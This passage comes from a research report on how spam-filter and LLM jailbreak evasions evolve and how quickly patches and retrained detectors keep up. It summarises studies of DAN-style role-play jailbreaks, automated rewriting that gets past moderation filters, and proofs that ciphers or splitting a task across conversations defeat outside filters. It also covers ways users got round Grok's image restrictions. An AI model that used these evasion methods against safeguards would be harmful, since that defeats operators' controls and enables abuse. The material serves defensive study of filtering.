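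Some tricks nearly disappeared after filters began to detect them, but others became more common. The table compares each trick's share of all spam. The Hotmail figures, from Goodman and colleagues, are for 2003 and 2004. The SpamAssassin figures, from Guerra and colleagues, cover the periods before and after a release first included a rule against the trick.

| Trick | Filter | Earlier share | Later share |
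|---|---|---|---|
| Writing ordinary letters as HTML codes | Hotmail | 5% | 0% |
| Splitting words with invisible HTML tags | Hotmail | 7% | 15% |
| Invalid Outlook message ID | SpamAssassin | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | SpamAssassin | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | SpamAssassin | 1% | 5% |

The Hotmail tricks differed in how many forms they could take. Legitimate emails rarely contain ordinary letters written as codes, so one check was enough to catch that trick. Spammers could split words in many ways, some hard to detect. This fits the mathematics of manipulation graphs, where the number of rewordings largely determines how long patching takes.

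The filters did not cause all of the declines. Spam that used HTML to disguise words had begun to decline by the end of 2003, about half a year before SpamAssassin released its rules against it. Other filters may have caught it earlier, or spammers may have found a technique they preferred.

Pu and Webb's *Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (2006) followed 495 SpamAssassin tests over time. According to Irwin and Friedman's *Spam Construction Trends*, 236 of the tests (48%) showed a trick dying out, 64 (13%) showed one that persisted, and the other 195 (39%) fluctuated or combined several patterns. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study on 169,274 spam emails from 2003 to 2007 and found that 51% died out, 31% persisted and 18% fluctuated.

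Both studies found that about half the tricks died out, but the match may be partly coincidence. Pu and Webb had not published their method of sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own. Irwin and Friedman's extinct group also includes tests that never matched much spam. Their fluctuating group would include most tricks that went away and came back, but also tricks that had a few busy months and vanished.

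Guerra and colleagues found that the share of spam that release 3.2.0 detected best fell sharply in 2007 and rose again in 2010. They suggest that spammers had returned to an old tactic because the newer release was worse at catching it. But their 2010 data end in February, so the rise is based on about two months of spam.

The other sign involves a group of emails that all six releases struggled with, even the best catching only a third of them. Most dated from before 2002. Guerra and colleagues think an earlier version of SpamAssassin had nearly eliminated this kind of spam and that the developers then stopped writing rules for it. This spam had begun to increase slightly in recent years. The developers seemed to concentrate on kinds of spam that made up at least 10% of the total, so a rare trick could survive without any rule against it.

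Many old tricks had stayed in use. In 2010, an older release was still the best match for about 40% of spam. Some spammers were probably using outdated software or had not noticed that their methods worked less well. An operator who retires a rule because most spammers have moved on will let these spammers' messages through again. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend combining old filters with new ones.

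Goodman and colleagues could not tell whether spam was getting harder to filter or whether spammers were only "rotating from one technique to another". Filters trained on recent spam did much better than filters trained on email even a few weeks old, so the tricks were clearly changing. But when they tested old and new filters on old and new email, they found that the email's age made no material difference to performance. One would expect roughly this result if the tricks kept changing without getting harder to catch.

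Most email users saw a steady level of spam filter failures. As much as 80% of email was spam by 2007, but only a small fraction of it reached people's inboxes, and Goodman and colleagues described the problem as stable at a tolerable level. Keeping the problem at that level took more and more work. Microsoft had trained its first filter on email labelled by 20 people and left it unchanged for many months. By 2007, Hotmail was asking more than 100,000 volunteers a day to label a message so that it could keep retraining its filter.

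## How fast do jailbreaks change, and can patches keep up?

Email providers held spam at a steady level only by retraining their filters more and more often. The speed of updates matters just as much for jailbreaks. In 2023, the jailbreaks shared online changed slowly enough for a detector retrained every week to catch nearly all of them. But developers updated the language models themselves only every few months, and some prompts kept working for most of a year.

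### Role-play prompts and voting sites

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Users soon found that they could get forbidden answers by asking the model to play a character with no rules. The best-known character was DAN, short for "do anything now". People posted these prompts on Reddit and Discord, where others copied and altered them.

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of the sites had marked 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. But the users of 28 accounts kept working on their prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 jailbreaks over 250 days.

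The website JailbreakChat let users vote on which jailbreaks still worked and listed the most popular first. Newcomers could copy a prompt from the top of the list without understanding why it worked.

Shen and colleagues sorted the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each larger family over 208 days. The original DAN family first appeared on 8 January 2023, reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later, and dropped out of the collection after 11 October. A later family combined role-play with several other tricks, and its prompts were more than twice as long as the original DAN family's.

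These figures measure how long people shared a prompt, which may differ from how long it worked. People sometimes post prompts that no longer work, or lose interest in ones that still do. A family with many prompts also tends to have a longer gap between its first and last posts. Shen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's patches ended the spread of the DAN family, but users may instead have preferred newer prompts.

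Some users tried to delay the patches. Jailbreaks usually reached the prompt websites about 23 days after they appeared on Reddit or Discord, but one family took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit. Its users had asked each other not to post it publicly, to avoid detection. A developer who watched only public forums would have found it nearly five months late.

*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues, 2025) reports that a short phrase that overrode a developer's instructions worked on OpenAI's leading models for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. No other jailbreak from this period is recorded as working for longer. The end date comes from a news report about OpenAI's new defence, so the phrase may have become less reliable before then. Williams-King and colleagues think attackers will keep winning while a new jailbreak is so much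 easier to write than a new defence is to build.

### What OpenAI's updates did to old jailbreaks

Shen and colleagues also measured how well the patches worked. They took 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and tested them on three dated versions of GPT-3.5, the model that then ran ChatGPT. They combined each prompt with 390 questions on subjects OpenAI's rules prohibited, and asked every question five times. For comparison, they asked the same questions without a jailbreak.

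| Version of GPT-3.5 | Success with no jailbreak | Average success of the jailbreaks | Success of the best jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| 13 June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| 6 November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

OpenAI's June version was barely harder to jailbreak than the March one, but the November version stopped most of the old prompts. The earliest of those prompts had been public since January, so they probably kept working for between five and ten months. The researchers tested the versions OpenAI offered to developers, so the company may have patched the ChatGPT website sooner.

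By November, GPT-3.5 was about four times as likely to answer a prohibited question on its own as one with a jailbreak attached. The new version even refused to add 1 and 1 if the request included an old jailbreak. Shen and colleagues infer that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard that recognised the jailbreaks themselves. This safeguard did not affect the prohibited questions that GPT-3.5 already answered without a jailbreak, many of which were about political campaigning or legal and financial advice.

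The safeguard also depended heavily on wording. When software reworded the old prompts or added typing errors, average success rose from 10.3% to between 26.9% and 38.8%, depending on the method. The best prompt went from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%. Users would typically have needed fewer than ten attempts to improve on the original prompt. The average was still well below March's 68.5%, so the patch kept some of its value.

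Of 129 jailbreak prompts from the smaller families, three still succeeded more than 80% of the time in November without any rewording. The debugging model would predict that some rare jailbreaks survive, because developers are least likely to hear about the ones people seldom use.

### A detector that labels its own training data

Retraining a large language model is slow and expensive. A developer can respond faster with a separate detector, a smaller classifier that checks each prompt before the model receives it. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a detector could keep up with new jailbreaks. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023, and trained a detector on the first month of data. When they left it unchanged, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

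Retraining a detector normally requires people to label the new prompts each time. Piet and colleagues used self-labelling instead, so people labelled only the first month of prompts. Each week after that, the current detector classified the new prompts as jailbreaks or harmless. The researchers treated these labels as correct, added the labelled prompts to the training data, and trained the next week's detector on everything collected so far.

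At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the unchanged detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the whole period, and the self-labelling detector missed 0.3%. Weekly retraining on human labels gave the same result as self-labelling.

A self-labelling detector, which learns from its own verdicts, avoids repeating its own mistakes if jailbreaks change in small steps. Suppose a detector recognises any prompt that differs from a known jailbreak in no more than two ways, and jailbreaks change in one way each week. An unchanged detector fails in the third week. A self-labelling detector recognises the first week's version and adds it to its examples, so the second week's version is only one change away from a known jailbreak. But if somebody writes a jailbreak that differs from the known ones in five ways, the detector labels it harmless, and the next detector learns to let it through.

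The method was also sensitive to how much data people labelled at the start. When they labelled only the first week, the self-labelling detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, at a false positive rate of 0.3%. With retraining every two months, it missed 4.5%, no better than a detector that was never retrained. Retraining on human labels instead kept misses below 0.5% on either schedule. When people labelled the full first month, monthly self-labelling did as well as weekly over the final month of data.

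Sudden changes were much harder to detect. Piet and colleagues generated jailbreaks with two automated methods absent from the training data. Of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful answer, the self-labelling detector caught 14% from one method and 10% from the other.

They therefore built a second system, called active monitoring, which looks at what a prompt does instead of how it is worded. When a prompt draws a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others, one at a time, and checks the answers. If at least five different kinds of harm appear, it flags the prompt as a jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 79% and 51% of the successful automated attacks. At a 1% false positive rate, it was less accurate than the detector on ordinary jailbreaks, but analysts could use it to find new ones that the detector had missed.

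The dataset probably understates how fast jailbreaks changed. About 3,000 of its 3,900 jailbreaks are random draws from only 76 JailbreakChat prompts, with different harmful requests attached. Piet and colleagues drew ten a day, favoring prompts that had many votes or were gaining votes quickly. Each prompt's wording therefore appeared about 40 times on average, and much of the drift came from changes in which prompts were popular. Shen and colleagues report that JailbreakChat stopped updating after May 2023, but the dataset includes its prompts until December because Piet and colleagues used later vote counts and dated each prompt from its peak in votes. They also left out multi-turn conversations and more than 1,000 role-play prompts that could not be reused for other requests.

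Their results also assume that attackers do not know about the detector and do not try to get past it. In Perdomo and colleagues' terms, ε is zero, because people wrote all the prompts to get past ChatGPT, before the detector existed. If a detector had blocked their prompts, many would have reworded them until one got through, as players do in Roblox. The 0.3% figure therefore shows that weekly retraining can keep up with jailbreaks that aren't aimed at the detector. Users who could see its decisions would probably get past it more often.

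### How many evasions are open at once

Even with weekly retraining, a new evasion works for a few days before the next patch. If evasions appear at an average rate of λ a day, and each lasts *L* days before the operator patches it, then

average number of open evasions = λ*L*

If an average of λ new evasions appear per day and each stays open for an average of *L* days, then the evasions that appear over 100 days stay open for a combined 100λ*L* days. Dividing by 100 gives an average of λ*L* open at any time. This result, called Little's law in queueing theory, holds even if evasions arrive unevenly, as long as the averages are stable.

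Suppose the members of the marb forum find a new evasion every two days, and the moderator takes six days to patch each one. λ is 0.5 and *L* is 6, so an average of three evasions are unpatched at any time. If she halves the delay to three days, the average falls to 1.5. Patching faster lowers the steady level of failures, but she still writes the same number of patches each week, and her rule set never becomes stable.

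A member needs only one open evasion to get past the filter. If evasions appear at random, the chance that none is open at a given moment is e^(−λ*L*), where λ*L* is the average number open at once. That chance is 5% when the average is three and 22% when it is 1.5. To leave members without an evasion 99% of the time, the moderator would have to patch each one within about half an hour.

Faster patching can help more than you would expect from these numbers, because evasions take time to spread. If one person uses a new trick on the first day and its use doubles every day, people use it 63 times in six days but only seven times in three. Patching after three days instead of six would prevent almost 90% of those uses. Jailbreaks in 2023 seem to have had a similar early period of about three weeks before they reached the prompt websites.

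The same formula gives a rough estimate of how many jailbreak families circulated at once. Shen and colleagues found 131 families in about a year, and people shared each for an average of roughly 57 days, so about 20 were circulating at a time. Some of these no longer worked, and the researchers could not count families that people kept private.

The formula doesn't account for how patching affects λ. A patch gives users a reason to look for a new evasion. If patching twice as fast makes the marb forum's members find evasions twice as often, three will still be open.

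### Does it pay to be faster?

In a Stackelberg game, one side, the leader, commits to a move, and the other side, the follower, sees it and responds. Most work on strategic classification treats the operator as the leader, because users respond to the published filter. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, proved that the order depends on how often each side updates, and that the slower side effectively moves first.

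They illustrate this with spam. If a filter stays the same for months, spammers have time to find the emails that get past it best. The operator should therefore choose a filter that will still work after they have adapted to it, which makes her the leader. But if the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email that gets past today's filter may fail tomorrow. Spammers then do best with emails that will still get through after the filter has adapted, which makes them the leaders.

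According to the theorem, each side's average results approach those of the game in which the slower side moves first. The proof needs several assumptions:

- One side updates so much more often than the other that it finishes adapting between the other's moves. In the general result, this gap has to grow without limit.
- Users learn well enough that, over time, their average result approaches that of the best single choice they could have stuck to.
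- Users adapt at a fixed pace, and the operator knows that pace and can choose to go faster or slower.
- The set of possible messages is fixed from the start, and each side always has exactly one best response to the other.
- Small changes in what either side does have limited effects on the results. If the operator is slower, her loss after users respond must also be convex, so that she cannot get stuck at a setting that only looks best.

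Convergence can take a long time. For a slow operator, the guaranteed limit on her average extra loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*^(1/4), where *T* is the number of times she has changed the filter, so halving the limit takes 16 times as many changes. If she updates the filter four times a year, the limit won't fall to half its value at the end of the first year until the end of the 16th year.

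In a zero-sum game, being the faster side never hurts, because that side can see what the other has done before it moves. For example, a moderator who can watch for digits or spaces, but not both, will pick the right one if members have to choose first.

Moderation is rarely zero-sum, since blocking a harmless post hurts both sides. Zrnic and colleagues give an example in which both sides do better if users lead. An operator predicts people's true quality from a score that they can inflate by up to *B* points. If *B* is 2 and the other quantities are set to 1, having users lead instead of the operator lowers the operator's avoidable error from 0.4 to 0.25 and raises the users' benefit from 0.4 to 0.5. When users lead, a fast operator gives the score less weight as soon as they inflate it, so they choose to inflate it by one point instead of two. If *B* is 1 or less, the order makes no difference.

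In other games, being faster is a disadvantage. Suppose some marb sellers hide their offers in pictures. The moderator rates the harm from each picture at 6 and the work of tracing and banning the seller at 7. If she decides case by case, she never traces anyone, and the sellers know this and carry on. If she commits for a year to tracing every seller, they stop, and she hardly ever has to do the work. Being able to change her mind quickly makes her threat hard to believe.

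The theorem doesn't cover users who choose their own pace. Zrnic and colleagues point out that if both sides want to lead, each may try to move more slowly than the other, and they may end up not interacting.

The relevant pace for jailbreaks is how fast users as a whole change their prompts. One person can try several rewordings in a minute, but a new prompt takes days or weeks to spread. In 2023 OpenAI updated GPT-3.5 every few months, so users had time to adapt and OpenAI was effectively the leader. Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks were longest in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT. This is consistent with users responding to each release, although longer prompts were not significantly more successful. Retraining a detector every week might make users the leader instead, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this because the detector still wouldn't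 change fast enough relative to the users.

### X's restrictions on Grok's image editing

In 2026, the operator of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, patched it repeatedly in response to complaints. Musk's social network X had built Grok's image editor into the site in late 2025, so anyone could take a picture from someone else's post and ask for an altered version. Many users asked for sexualised images of real people, including children. The research group AI Forensics analysed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Computer Weekly reported its finding that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and that 81% of those people appeared to be women.

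X first limited image generation and editing in the week of 5 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Virginia said in a later complaint that X had restricted some image features to paying users but people could still produce abusive images, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Charging for a tool reduces the number of people who can misuse it, but paying users can still make the same images.

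On 12 January the British regulator Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X. California's attorney general also began one, and several countries blocked Grok or started their own inquiries, as Channels TV's *Musk's Grok barred from undressing images after global backlash* (2026) recounts. On 14 January X announced a second restriction, under which the Grok account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. X also said it would stop all users from generating such images in places where they were illegal.

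That evening, reporters quoted by TechYes could still use a free account to make a revealing image of a person. The Washington Times (2026) noted the next day that multiple reports suggested the block was not yet working, and TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. The reporters had used the separate Grok app, while X had announced a change to the Grok account on its social network. X may have patched one channel and left the other open. Musk partly blamed "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts, but users don't need to hack anything to switch to the app.

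In June, five months after the second restriction, WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women on Grok's website. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reports that guides to getting round the restrictions were circulating publicly. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) adds that users had replaced direct requests with veiled descriptions, much as marb sellers switched to "the stone". Some of the images became unavailable after WIRED asked about them, but removing images does not stop people from making more.

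Some of what WIRED found could have dated from before January. But in June, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X's Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* that new research showed users could still generate such images. None of these reports gives an attack success rate measured the same way before and after a restriction, so the January patches may have stopped most attempts or very few. In preliminary findings published around the same time as Hutchinson's report, Canada's privacy commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions were effective.

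The legal response has been much slower than the patches. Ofcom welcomed X's announcement on 15 January but kept its investigation open. Before Ofcom can make a final decision against a company, it must issue a provisional one and let the company respond. The case was still open on 14 October, nine months after it began, when Ofcom last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026).

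*xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reported in July that xAI had sued a man who used Grok to make such images of adults and children. *Elon Musk's Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that several people sued in November over naked images that they say Grok made from their childhood photos.

On 23 November Virginia and Oregon each sued X, SpaceX and the former xAI businesses. Virginia says its investigators were still getting inconsistent results from Grok shortly before it sued, more than ten months after the first restriction. X replied that users had deliberately bypassed its safeguards and that it had since tightened them.

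Both states argue that the companies misled consumers about those safeguards. Oregon also argues that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice, for which state law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per wilful violation. If the court agrees, a company could be liable for releasing a poorly protected tool even if it patched every evasion soon after someone complained.

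## Do defences built from past evasions stop new ones?

A fast patch does little good if it stops only the reported wording. Suppose members of the marb forum have 200 usable evasions, in 10 families of 20 similar wordings, and invent another family of 20 every month. The moderator writes a patch every two days, or 15 a month. If each patch stops one wording, she falls further behind, because members gain 20 wordings a month and lose 15. If each patch stops a whole family, she clears the backlog within a month and then needs only one patch a month. Whether she catches up depends on how far her patches generalise, and researchers have measured this for language models.

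### One jailbreak expanded into a thousand

The best results for patching come from *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which found that a single example of a jailbreak can be enough to block most others of its kind. The study tested six jailbreak strategies on three language models. Two use another model, either to refine a prompt until it works or to steer a conversation gradually towards a forbidden subject. The others put the request in code, embed it in an unfinished document, precede it with many examples of an assistant complying, or ask the model to attach a warning instead of refusing. A classifier, Llama Guard 2, checked prompts before they reached each target model.

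The method expands each observed jailbreak into many variants:

1. The operator finds one prompt that succeeded.
2. A language model summarises the strategy behind it, then writes a new prompt that uses the same strategy to ask for something else harmful.
3. The operator repeats this until there are about 1,000 attempts for each strategy, covering many kinds of harm.
4. The operator mixes these with an equal number of harmless prompts and retrains the classifier.
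5. The operator adjusts the classifier's threshold so that the system refuses about as many prompts as before.

The variants ask for different things but share a strategy, so the classifier can learn to recognise the strategy itself.

Retraining on one example of each strategy cut the success rate of new prompts that used the same strategies by 99.6%. Peng and colleagues also tested altered versions of the strategies, such as ones that used a different code or added misspellings, and success on these fell by 93.6%. If half of all attempts had succeeded before retraining, about 2 in 1,000 would succeed afterwards with the original strategies and 32 in 1,000 with the altered ones.

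When the researchers retrained the classifier on the observed jailbreaks alone, 12% of attempts still succeeded, averaged over the original and altered strategies. With 1,000 variants per strategy, only 1.3% succeeded, even though many of the variants didn't copy the example faithfully.

### Pattern-matching rules and retrained classifiers

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the same examples and variants.

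| Method | How it works | Effect on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-matching rules | A language model writes patterns that match jailbreaks but no known harmless prompts | Strong on the original strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Retrained classifier | The operator retrains the input classifier | Strongest on both |
| Similarity classifier | A simple classifier learns from numerical summaries of the prompts | Much weaker on altered strategies |
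| Examples for the classifier | The input classifier receives the five most similar jailbreaks along with each new prompt | Loses less on altered strategies |
| Added reminder | The system adds text that reminds the target model of its principles | Sometimes better on altered strategies, but gains little from more variants |

After just one example, the pattern-matching rules cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold. But these rules depend on particular wording, and they lost much more of their effect on the altered strategies than the retrained classifier did.

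All five methods made the system refuse more harmless prompts, and the retrained classifier had the smallest increase. The test probably favoured that classifier, because the harmless prompts came from WildChat, a collection of questions people sent to ChatGPT, and the researchers had retrained it on other WildChat prompts. The original classifier had probably not been trained on any of them. WildChat had also been filtered to remove inappropriate material, so the test may have contained few of the sensitive but harmless questions that filters tend to block.

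The researchers had prepared the altered strategies in advance, so none was designed specifically to get past the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that people who know how the method works might create jailbreaks that evade it.

### Protection rarely reaches the next family

The altered jailbreaks still belonged to known families, and filters do much worse on unfamiliar ones. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a version of Llama Guard on three kinds of jailbreak that were new to it. The filter caught 50% of those that wrapped the request in a harmless-looking template, 20% of those that hid it in program code and 12% of those that encoded it.

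*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) also found that small classifiers generalised poorly to unfamiliar attacks, but noted that they need few enough resources to be updated continually. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025), training on techniques drawn from some past jailbreaks gave good protection against unseen ones, while training on techniques from others gave less.

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of patching in use. It describes a filter that the security company Sangfor sells to businesses for their chatbots. When Sangfor's staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples, and language models write about 4,000 training items, half of them harmless. The system keeps every item that the current filter gets wrong or classifies with low confidence, along with some of the easier ones. It then trains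 a new filter on everything kept so far. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours.

Ming and colleagues followed six patches between April and June 2026. The table gives the filter's F1 score, which combines recall and precision, on each threat.

| Threat, in order of patching | Before any patch | Just before its own patch | Just after its own patch | After all six |
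|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that risks physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Mathematical symbols as a disguise | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Each patch nearly stopped the threat it targeted but did little against the others. The first five patches together raised the score on mathematical disguises by about 11 points, and the sixth, aimed at those disguises, raised it by another 28. Patches did generalise within a family of evasions. On published jailbreaks of the same three kinds, which Sangfor had not used for training, the final filter scored between 92 and 97. Old evasions did not start working again, because each new filter was also trained on all the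 earlier threats.

The patches also corrected different errors. The original filter caught only 43% of harmful gambling requests, and the patch raised this to 99%. In role-play, the original filter already caught 97% of harmful requests but also blocked 67% of harmless ones, and the patch reduced this share to 2%.

Fifteen new threats needed patches in two months, about one every four days, and the system dealt with 14 of them. The exception was an attack in a language that the models generating the training data were weak in. At a day per patch, an average of about 0.25 confirmed threats would be unpatched at any time, so there would usually be none. But this excludes the time before anyone notices a threat, which could be much longer. Some threats are also hard to notice. Ming and colleagues tested the system from *AdaptiveGuard*, which updates itself when prompts look unusual, and it never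 reacted to the two kinds of misinformation because their wording was ordinary.

### What happened over 20 rounds

Two months of patching is too short to show whether a filter eventually stops improving. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran a longer experiment in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), repeatedly retraining a model on examples that people had written to fool it. The task was reading comprehension, not moderation. Online workers wrote statements about one of ten paragraphs, and the model had to decide whether each statement followed from the paragraph.

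The researchers compared three ways of collecting statements for training:

- Workers wrote statements without seeing a model.
- Workers tried to fool a model that stayed the same throughout.
- Workers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round on all the statements collected so far.

Workers who could see a model earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it, if other workers agreed on the correct answer. All three methods ran for 20 rounds of 550 statements, about one round a day. Experts wrote a separate test of about 1,000 statements without trying to fool any model.

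After four rounds, training on statements written without a model had produced the most accurate results. Wallace and colleagues suggest that the adversarial statements were so varied and difficult that a model could not learn much from a few of them. With more rounds, the method that kept updating the model became the most accurate, and by round 20 it led to 26% fewer errors than statements written without a model. Workers also fooled the updated model less often as the rounds went on, while their success against the unchanged model stayed about the same.

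The researchers stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy was starting to level off. By then, the best model had trained on about 700 statements per paragraph. It was right 84.4% of the time, compared with 93.2% for people, so it still made more than twice as many errors as they did. A newer model trained on the same statements reached 85.8%, so the choice of model explains only a little of the remaining gap.

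The improvement was also confined to the ten paragraphs. On two standard tests with other material, the retrained models did about as well as the original model. Like Sangfor's patches, the 20 rounds of retraining helped with cases like those already covered but did little for others.

### Automated rewriting against an unchanging filter

*EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on past evasions. They began with 5,002 posts from Chinese platforms that had escaped moderation until users reported them. The posts contained pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, or advertising that directed people elsewhere. They grouped posts with similar aims and tricks into 229 clusters.

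For each cluster, a language model rewrote the posts using a strategy for disguising them. The filter allowed or blocked each rewrite and gave a reason, and a separate check judged whether a reader could still recognise the harmful meaning. A rewrite counted as a success only if the filter allowed it and the harmful meaning was still recognisable. Over twelve rounds, the model used these results to revise its strategy, keeping each revision only if it scored better.

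On average, 80.3% of the rewrites succeeded against seven leading language models used as filters, ranging from 73.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 88.8% for GLM 5.1. The same models missed 38.4% of the posts without any further rewriting, so the attacker roughly doubled the failure rate, mostly in the early rounds.

Jian and colleagues also fine-tuned three much smaller models on moderation data from a real platform.

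| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

Only Qwen3-4B improved, mainly on pornography, where the attacker's success rate fell from 98.6% to 79.0%. The change in Qwen3-8B is small enough to be chance. The training data were 5,000 ordinary posts that experts had labelled as harmful or harmless, and included none of the attacker's rewrites. The experiment therefore shows that training on ordinary moderation data does little to help a small model resist a persistent evader, but it does not test whether a filter can learn from the evasions that got past it.

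The 80.3% figure also depends on the attacker. When the researchers attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro with Qwen3-32B instead of the usual DeepSeek model, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9%. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, it was 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused to write the posts. The attacker received a written reason for every decision, while a Roblox player sees only hash signs. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score.

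In other ways the figure may be too low. People reviewed 166 rewrites that had got past a filter but that the automatic check had counted as no longer recognisable, and judged 128 of them still harmful. Switching to another filter would not have solved the problem, since rewrites developed against one leading model succeeded against another about half the time.

### When both sides adapt

In the experiment by Jian and colleagues, the attacker had twelve rounds to adapt to a filter that never changed, like a member of the marb forum trying new spellings all night while the moderator is asleep. His success shows how easily a determined person can find holes in her filter, but not how many will remain after she patches the ones he found, or how long he will need to find the next. Peng and colleagues tested the other half of the cycle, in which the defender patches once and the attackers do not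 respond.

To test the full cycle, researchers would retrain the filter on the successful rewrites, let the attacker start again, and repeat both steps many times at a fixed false positive rate. If the attacker succeeded less often or needed more attempts each time, the patches would be leaving fewer evasions to find.

Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *DARWIN*. Their automated attacker collects jailbreak strategies from public sources, combines and changes them, and learns from its failures. The researchers repeatedly retrained a filter on attacks against its latest version while the attacker's collection grew from 50 strategies to 200. They left some families of jailbreak out of the training to test whether the filter would still stop them.

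The attacker's success rate with those unseen families fell from 54% to 26%. When the attacker kept using the same 50 strategies, further training lowered the rate only to 49%. The filter therefore gained much more from a wider variety of tricks than from more examples of familiar ones. Quadrupling the number of strategies roughly halved the success rate. If that pattern continued, another halving would take about 800 strategies, but two measurements are too few to establish the pattern.

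Later filters also resisted earlier attackers better, so the old patches kept working. But new attacks still got through, and Qi and colleagues describe a "recurring attack-defense gap". This pattern is closer to a slowly falling failure rate than to a stable rule set. The attacker was a program with a limited number of attempts, so the experiment does not show how people would respond over several years.

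A filter can stop some new evasions by blocking anything that looks strange. To prevent this, Qi and colleagues disguised harmless requests in the same ways as harmful ones and trained the filter on both. It then allowed 80% of a set of harmless requests chosen because filters often block them. It allowed 59% when trained without the disguised harmless requests, and 25% when trained without any harmless requests. These stricter versions caught more attacks.

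### Limits on any filter outside the model

Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain assumptions, no filter that checks a language model's prompts or answers from outside the model can be perfect. Under those assumptions, patching can't make such a filter perfect either.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, considered a filter that judges answers by their meaning. Their main proof rests on these assumptions:

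- A user can describe any reversible way of transforming a text, and the model will apply it correctly to its answer.
- The filter sees only the transformed answer and does not know which transformations the user can reverse.
- A disguised version of a banned text is also banned if the user can turn it back into the original.

Such a filter has to allow everything or block everything. Suppose it allows text A and blocks text B. Some reversible transformation turns B into A, so whenever A reaches the filter, the user may have asked for B in disguise. The filter must therefore block A too, and the same argument applies to every other text it allows. The codes that Toontown's players made out of jumps and stock phrases worked the same way.

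In practice, the user needs a transformation, such as a cipher, that works even if they don't know the banned answer beforehand. An operator could block text that looks encrypted, but this would also block some harmless messages. Models in 2023 also often made mistakes when following complicated instructions, but Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model able to run code could satisfy the first assumption.

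They also describe how a user can split a forbidden task into harmless parts, request each in a separate conversation, and combine the answers. Even a filter that checks both the prompt and the answer can miss this, because each conversation is harmless by itself. The user must know how the parts fit together. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough to spell out any text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character text would take 8,000 conversations, which an operator who monitored accounts might well notice.

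Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by monitoring users and limiting what untrusted users and inputs can reach. An operator could also use an allowlist, which permits only prompts and answers approved in advance, but this would remove much of the model's usefulness. The proof does not cover filters that examine what happens inside the model.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved a different limit, for filters that check prompts. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model for which harmful prompts can be written so that a filter can't tell them from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, that the filter runs much faster than the model, and that the filter has no access to the model's internals when it checks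 a prompt.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. In the version that Ball and colleagues use, the solver starts with a number *r* and squares it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n*. The result is

*r*^(2^*t*) mod *n*

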